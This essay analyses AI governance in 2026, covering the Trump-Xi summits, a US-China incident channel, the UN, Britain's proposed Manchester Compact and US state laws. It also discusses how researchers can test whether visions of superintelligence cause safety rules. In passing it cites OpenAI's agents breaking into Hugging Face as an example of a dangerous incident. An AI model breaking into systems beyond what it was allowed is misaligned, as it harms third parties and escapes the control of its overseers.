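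In July, Trump confirmed that AI would be on the agenda when Xi came to Washington. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concession on technology. Chen thought Trump wanted a success before the midterm elections and would return to containing China afterwards.

Trump told the United Nations that global control of AI was a "globalist scheme". Two days later, he and Xi met at the White House and agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel and that analysts valued the working groups,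 even though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

Chen's forecast was mostly right, since nothing in the announcement limits what a company may build. But the channel can still be useful. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American state, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel works only if somebody answers, though, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon.

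The White House also announced that the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xi apparently does not feel bound by this. In *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), the state news agency Xinhua's account of the November meeting, Xi refers to artificial intelligence and Trump to super intelligence. The difference could matter for the channel, because the officials who run it have to know whether "SI incidents" include a faulty chatbot or only a system that people cannot stop.

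The two accounts differed more at the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails". Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but not how to define it. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported that he said the two countries would work out joint safety measures.

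In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent says the US and China agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Xinhua reports that Xi asked both countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and to keep AI under human control at all times, but it does not mention the military rule or any guardrails.

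Where assurance is enough, it works only because each government knows what the other has promised, so a promise that only one party describes is weak. Biden and Xi affirmed an older and firmer version of the military rule in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published this. Bessent's rule covers many more weapons, but he did not define a "major" action or explain how either side would check compliance.

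Agreement between the two governments is easier to explain on this subject than on others, because neither president gains by letting software start a war. Bessent said the rule had "nothing to do with competition", and he was largely right. The American position hardened on subjects that do affect the race. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new controls to strain the two countries' détente.

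### The United Nations or two presidents

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China says it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats argued that the panel exceeded the UN's authority.

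China has good reasons to prefer the UN. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, and many poorer countries use Chinese models or want Chinese training and equipment. China can use the forum to present American chip controls as an injustice to everyone. General Assembly resolutions do not bind members, so China can lead the discussion without accepting limits on its own laboratories. China also benefits from bilateral talks with Washington, which give it equal standing, and it has pursued both kinds of talks.

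China is also setting up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Just before Xi opened the World AI Conference in July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to establish it. As Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, it will have its headquarters in Shanghai, and state media describe its purpose as promoting global AI governance. That description includes no limits on developers. Xi also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and access to a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. These offers suit a vision of AI as a tool for development and earn China goodwill.

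George Chen, a consultant who attended the conference, sees the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains and includes Japan, Britain, Australia and India. Neither group's purpose is to prevent loss of control of AI.

The United States also has self-interested reasons to prefer bilateral talks. It has the strongest models and the best chips, so it would lose the most from a global limit on frontier AI. In a bilateral negotiation, Trump can discuss AI alongside tariffs and farm exports, and exclude chip controls. Bilateral talks are also defensible on practical grounds, because almost all the companies near the frontier are American or Chinese, and two governments can agree and check on each other more easily than 193 can.

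The main argument against leaving other countries out of an agreement is that a disaster would harm them too. In the game, they would lose everything if superintelligence went wrong, but they cannot choose between caution and speed. This gives them a strong claim to take part, although most have no superintelligence projects to restrain.

Trump objects to limits on AI rather than to large meetings. On 2 September 2026, the G20 innovation ministers, chaired by the United States, issued a statement by consensus, and China took part. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, presents the statement as an answer to the new Shanghai organisation and lists the statement's subjects as pro-innovation policy, the workforce, intellectual property, standards and investment in supply chains. Governments with very different visions could sign because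 the statement included no request to slow down.

The American position on international AI agreements changed faster than American interests did, so interests alone do not explain it. In March 2024 the Biden administration sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored, and a few months later the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one. The United States was already the leading AI power, probably by a wider margin than now. What changed was the vision, since the Trump administration sees international rules as a threat to winning. Both resolutions were non-binding, however, so they do not show that Biden would have accepted binding limits.

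China's record fits the game less well. If its leaders believe that the gains will be shared, they should have little to lose from caution, and they could offer to limit their own companies to test American intentions. They have not done so, perhaps because they fear that limits would fix China in second place, or because they want the legitimacy of calling for control more than control itself. Whatever it believes about superintelligence, a country that is behind also has an interest in rules that restrain the country ahead.

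### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants both of them in one agreement. Burnham first presented the idea in September, pitching Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He has since proposed the four guardrails of the Manchester Compact.

Britain is a plausible broker in some respects. It persuaded China and the United States to sign the Bletchley Declaration, and AISI has more experience of testing frontier models than almost any other public body. But Chinese officials may doubt its neutrality, because it belongs to Pax Silica and rejected the Paris declaration, which China signed. Burnham will also need to propose a text with enough practical detail, since British officials objected that the Paris declaration had too little.

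The larger obstacle is Trump, who will still be president when G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). Although the G20 normally works by consensus, its leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 without the United States, which had stayed away. But a compact on frontier AI would achieve little without the country that has most of the frontier companies. G20 declarations are not treaties, so even a successful compact would have only political force unless members wrote it into their own laws. Britain has postponed its own law to wait for the compact, Business Quarter reports.

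Clark thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. If he is right, governments would also have only 13 months after the summit to turn principles into inspections.

Burnham could learn from the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and both went on testing underground for decades. A rule about releasing AI models would resemble the ban on atmospheric tests, since everyone can see a release. A company's use of an unreleased model to design the next one would be harder to detect, more like an underground test.

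Trump and Xi could therefore accept most of the compact without letting anyone see the research that worries Burnham most. Of his four guardrails, independent checks come closest to covering that research, but only if the experts can enter American and Chinese laboratories and publish what they find. METR's work at Anthropic is the nearest example so far, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from it, and a government would have more reason to hide such evidence from a rival state.

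## How to tell whether a vision caused a safety norm

To show that a vision caused a safety norm, a researcher has to rule out other causes that would have produced the same norm. For example, Andy Burnham wants independent experts to check how AI laboratories manage risk, and Donald Trump rejects any global rule that might let them in. Each position fits the leader's vision of superintelligence, but most of the leading laboratories are American, so a British and an American leader might have disagreed about inspection even if neither had ever mentioned superintelligence. Most comparisons of AI visions don't rule out such other causes, although they supply some of the evidence needed to do so.

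### What researchers have compared

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) examines 14 official documents on AI strategy from China, the United States, France and Germany, most of them from 2017 and 2018. The four governments told nearly the same story. They presented AI as a historic break that nobody could stop, warned that a country that fell behind would lose its prosperity and security, and concluded that such an uncertain future called for strong leadership. The paper points out that this story is inconsistent, because if nobody can stop AI, it is hard to see what leaders have left to shape.

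The governments promised quite different futures. Germany wanted ethical AI in its factories, and France wanted AI that would detect diseases early and clean up city transport. The United States promised a free market that would empower American workers, and China promised systems that would keep society stable by sensing and forecasting trouble.

Bareis and Katzenbach think national AI strategies can lead to lock-in, because the strategies also allocate money and set rules, and a government that abandons its bold promises loses face. Their abstract presents lock-in as something the strategies already produce, but in the paper's argument they write only that the strategies "might even lead to lock-in effects". The cautious wording is right because the study did not follow budgets over time.

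A change of government is a reasonable test of whether a vision is locked in. Britain's funding for AISI survived one, but on his first day back in office Trump revoked Biden's executive order requiring developers to report their safety tests. Spending on staff and buildings seems to lock a vision in more firmly than an executive order does, so safety norms that exist only on paper may be easier to undo.

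Strategy documents are also limited as evidence about causes. They state the vision and the policy in the same text, often the same paragraph, so reading them cannot show which came first. Readers may disagree, too, about how much the visions differ. Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, studied 31 American, Chinese and EU documents and emphasised the similarities. All three governments described AI as a useful tool with manageable risks. Both findings can be right, since the other study examined what kind of society AI would serve, while this one examined how governments describe AI itself. But a researcher who wants to attribute different safety norms to different visions could choose the question that makes the visions look different.

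Interviews can reveal views that official texts leave out. Vanessa Richter, whose thesis compares Germany, the United States and China, worked with Katzenbach and another colleague to interview 40 people in those countries from industry, government, universities, the media and campaign groups. They found three competing visions in each country. In the United States, officials and companies promoted a race for dominance, and companies also presented AI as a key technology that they could largely regulate themselves. Academics, campaigners and journalists replied that AI is a tool and does nothing on its own. Chinese interviewees trusted AI to solve social problems but doubted that China could make its own chips, and complained that investors chased quick returns. Only the idea of a race was prominent in all three countries.

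In the interviews, some employees of American technology companies also described AI more modestly than their employers did in public. A company can therefore publicly promote a vision that many of its staff do not hold. But interviews with 40 people cannot show how common a view is, and the Chinese group included no campaigners or journalists (the journalists the researchers approached declined to take part). Interviews from a single period also cannot show whether a belief came before or after a rule.

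*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. MIRI, which wants a halt to superintelligence, represents those who warn of extinction. The American investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" represents accelerationists. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who are more concerned with present harms to marginalised people. The paper compares the texts on what future they want, who gains and loses in it, what science is for, and how much choice people still have. It finds that each camp treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, which is a global off switch for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen and community control for DAIR.

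Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three camps deterministic, which is too strong. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse unless somebody repairs it is not a fatalist. One manifesto also cannot represent everyone in a camp. The two researchers also find the same way of thinking in government policy, including Biden's 2023 executive order, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A simpler explanation for that threshold is that officials can count calculations before anyone has tested the model. Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers and suggest interviewing the people involved. A resemblance between a manifesto and a rule is a good reason to look for a link, but it does not prove that one exists.

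### The objection that an imaginary explains everything

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models from sale. A scholar could explain this by the American vision of winning, since officials who want to win should guard a national asset. If the department had left the models on sale, the scholar could have cited the same vision, since officials who want to win should leave companies alone. Because the vision fits both outcomes, it doesn't explain why the department chose one over the other.

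Sheila Jasanoff helped to coin the term "sociotechnical imaginary", but in *Renewing the Future*, a paper on energy, she and Simmet (2021) admit that it is tempting to use imaginaries to explain "whatever seems to be working or not working". Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, raises a problem with comparing imaginaries. The parts of the definition vary separately, so a vision can have strong institutions behind it but little public support, or the reverse. Two visions that both count as imaginaries may therefore be quite different kinds of thing.

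Maxigas and ten Oever (2023), in *Overcoming Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, think the concept of imaginaries has reached the limits of what it can explain because it neglects power and the physical properties of technology. Their criticism applies to AI. Chinese companies, for example, may talk about applications because they lack advanced chips, regardless of the future they imagine. Maxigas and ten Oever would rather study ideology, but a careless scholar could make ideology fit every outcome too.

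Jasanoff and Simmet reply that this misuses the concept. They treat an imaginary as a tool for interpreting how people come to want one future and stop considering others, not as an independent variable that drives events from outside. *Methodological Pointers*, from the Harvard STS Program, which Jasanoff directs, likewise advises that comparison need not look for causal connections that hold across cases.

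This reply is consistent, but anyone who accepts it cannot also claim that a vision produced a safety rule. Many scholars do want to explain outcomes. In *Shaping the future*, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne review 306 articles that use the concept, and they list as one of its benefits that it helps explain why political systems reach different results. They think visions of the future both explain events and need explaining themselves, and that researchers should examine their methods more closely.

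The concept of an imaginary does at least exclude some visions. Hendriks and colleagues describe a study of Swedish plans to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Experts and some policymakers supported the plans, but they never gained wide public support, so the vision behind them never became an imaginary. To test whether a vision caused a norm, a researcher would also have to write down in advance what the vision rules out. Trump's vision of winning, for instance, should rule out a binding limit on American AI training that does not also bind China. If he signed one, the vision would have failed as an explanation.

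### Four rival explanations

Commercial interest, position in the AI race, political institutions, and accidents or new AI abilities could each explain a safety norm even if no vision influenced it. Each explanation leads to predictions that a researcher can check.

| Explanation | What one would see if it were right and visions did nothing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | Governments are strictest with foreign firms; firms that sell similar products write similar rules; rules change when the money does | Someone accepts a large cost that no customer, investor or court demanded |
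| Position in the race | Countries or firms at the same distance from the frontier behave alike; their stance changes when they gain or lose ground | The stance changes but the gap does not |
| Political institutions | A country regulates AI much as it regulates drugs or banks; new leaders change the speeches more than the laws | Bodies with similar powers write opposite rules |
| Accidents or new abilities | Rules change soon after an event, wherever people know of it, and deal with what went wrong | Rules come before any event, or governments react to the same event in opposite ways |

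Like the concept of an imaginary, these explanations can be stretched to fit opposite outcomes. Position in the race, for example, could explain why a leading country resists limits, since it has the most to lose, or why it accepts them, since it can slow down and stay ahead. A researcher has to choose one version before looking at the evidence.

A vision partly explains why two governments act differently when they have similar interests, positions, institutions and information, and each acts as its earlier statements would suggest. Germany and Britain nearly met these conditions after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. Both were rich democracies far from Japan, and they learned of the accident at the same time. Within months Germany decided to close all its reactors by 2022, while Britain kept its plans to build new ones. The accident cannot explain the difference, but institutions might.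 Germany's voting system had given an anti-nuclear party seats in parliament for decades, while a British party with similar support would have won very few. Even a good comparison therefore usually leaves more than one possible explanation.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The United States' position in the AI race explains the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic better than commercial interest does. The leading country has reason to keep its strongest models from rivals, as it already did with chips. Commercial interest is a poor explanation because the action kept an American company's best products off the market for nearly three weeks. Officials might have wanted to help a competitor, but they also asked OpenAI to limit a release. Institutions explain why officials used export law, which was already available, since Congress had passed no law on licensing AI. New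 abilities explain the timing if the models' hacking skills alarmed officials, as the order Trump had signed ten days earlier suggests.

That leaves little for the vision of winning to explain, except perhaps which ability alarmed officials. A good test would be a model that was poor at hacking but could automate most AI research. Suppose American and British officials saw the same test results, and the Americans let the model pass while the British urged a delay. The comparison would be between the advice each group gave, since the British could not force a delay. The difference would fit their governments' visions, but it could also arise because a government with no leading company of its own finds it easier to recommend delay.

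### Washington and the states

Comparing California with the federal government is a cleaner test, because both face the same Chinese competitors, learn of the same accidents and deal with the same companies. Competition with China and accidents therefore cannot explain why California requires safety frameworks and the White House does not.

Commercial interest could explain part of the pattern. California, which has most of the laboratories, mainly requires disclosure, while Illinois, which has far fewer, requires independent audits. But Illinois passed its law last, when AI was more capable, so the timing could explain the stricter law just as well.

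The federal system explains how the three states with frontier AI laws were able to act, since it lets states legislate where Congress has not. Party politics may explain why they wanted to, since Democrats governed all three and a Republican was in the White House. Governor Newsom and Trump disagree about whether safety rules threaten the American lead, but a researcher cannot separate that disagreement from party loyalty in these three states. A similar law in a Republican state would help separate the two, as would a Democratic president who kept Trump's approach. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to protect state AI laws suggests that party does not fully explain support for these laws, though some senators may have been defending the states' powers rather than AI safety.

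### Trump in September and November

Trump seemed to change his mind in the autumn of 2026. On 22 September he called international control of AI a "globalist scheme", but on 19 November he discussed "minimum guardrails" with Xi Jinping. The Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* explains that one person's vision is not a sociotechnical imaginary, so the American imaginary could have stayed the same while Trump changed his tone.

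The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face cannot explain a change after September, because it happened before the UN speech. The race probably doesn't explain it either, since it did not change much in two months and the Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before the November summit. Commercial interest is a more promising explanation, because a president who is also negotiating over tariffs and farm exports has a reason to sound agreeable about AI. Institutions also made agreement easy, since he could promise guardrails without asking Congress.

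But Trump's position may have changed little. In both months he rejected rules for everyone and accepted talks with Xi, so the apparent shift comes mostly from comparing what he said to different audiences.

### Companies with similar frameworks

Altman promises abundance, Amodei warns of catastrophe and Zuckerberg wants everyone to have a personal superintelligence. But by early 2025 their companies had all published safety frameworks with much the same design. The differences between their visions cannot explain why the frameworks are alike.

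Institutions and commercial interest explain the spread of safety frameworks well. The Seoul commitments asked companies to publish them, and laws followed. A framework also reassures customers and requires little of a company until a model reaches a threshold. Competition explains just as well why companies weakened their promises to pause, since companies with different visions did so at around the same time.

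Visions are more useful for explaining who went first and what the frameworks covered. Anthropic wrote the first framework in 2023, when no law required it, although it also had a commercial reason to do so because it sells itself as careful. Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included. This matches Zuckerberg's main worry, which is that a few companies will control superintelligence, not that nobody will. But Meta's models were also behind its rivals', so automated research may have seemed further away. The contrast between Musk's warnings and xAI's safety ratings is evidence against visions having a strong effect.

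A better test would compare how different places adopt the same idea. Hendriks and colleagues describe a study by Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff that did this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's model of innovation. Britain used the model for a project centred on Cambridge University, Portugal for a nationwide network, and Singapore for global alliances meant to make up for its small size. Safety frameworks could be studied the same way, since they began at one company and are now law on two continents. If lawmakers' visions matter, the laws should differ in which dangers they cover as well as in their deadlines and fines.

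### Following the drafts

When several explanations fit an outcome, researchers can sometimes distinguish between them by examining the order of events within the decision, a method political scientists call process tracing. They reconstruct who proposed what, who objected, which words changed between drafts and what reasons people gave at the time. They then ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the vision had mattered and how likely it would be if it had not.

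Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a vision caused a rule, then finds a speech about superintelligence that a leader gave the month before the rule. In this invented example, such a speech would exist 95% of the time if the vision caused the rule, and 80% of the time if it did not, because leaders often talk about AI. Finding the speech therefore raises the probability that the vision caused the rule only from 50% to 54%.

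An internal memo would be much stronger evidence if it showed that an official overrode the companies' objections to add a clause on loss of control and cited the speech as the reason. If such a memo would turn up 30% of the time when the vision mattered and 3% of the time when it did not, finding it would raise the probability that the vision mattered from 50% to 91%. Failing to find one would lower it only to 42%, because officials seldom write down their reasons so clearly.

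Part of the sequence is public for the June 2026 order. Trump signed it only after the time for examining a new model had fallen from 90 days to 30. His stated reason, protecting the American lead, came from the vision, but technology companies also wanted less oversight. If records showed that they had asked for 30 days before Trump objected, commercial interest would explain the number, and the vision would look more like a justification than a cause. The shelved draft was otherwise nearly identical to the signed order, so finding out why the order deals with hacking and not with self-improvement would require still earlier drafts.

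China publishes many draft rules for comment, so it is possible to see some of the changes made before a rule is final. The Cyberspace Administration's draft rules on generative AI, issued in April 2023, applied to developing the technology as well as offering it to the public. The final version, issued in July, added an exemption for AI that an organisation does not offer to the public. Six more agencies joined in issuing it, including the planning commission that now runs much of AI Plus.

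This sequence fits the vision of AI as a tool for development, which the planning commission exists to promote. It also fits commercial interest, since companies had three months to complain. To tell which mattered more, a researcher would need to know who asked for the exemption. Commercial interest explains more if companies asked for it and the commission only agreed, while the vision explains more if the commission insisted on it before companies had commented. The Chinese government has not published the agencies' discussions and may never do so.

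Most decisions about AI leave similar gaps in the evidence. The Harvard STS Program warns that official texts tend to favour the views of elites and recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Interviews can fill some gaps, but officials may remember their reasons as nobler or more consistent than they were. Documents written at the time are better evidence, and lawsuits sometimes make them public.

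Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an email that Sam Altman sent him in May 2015, before the company existed. Altman wrote that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. So he believed in a race before he had a company that could profit from that belief. In 2018 OpenAI published a charter in which it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. That promise is a safety norm, and a fear of racing explains it more naturally than a wish for profit does. But OpenAI was still a non-profit with almost nothing to sell, so it gave up very little by making the promise at the time.
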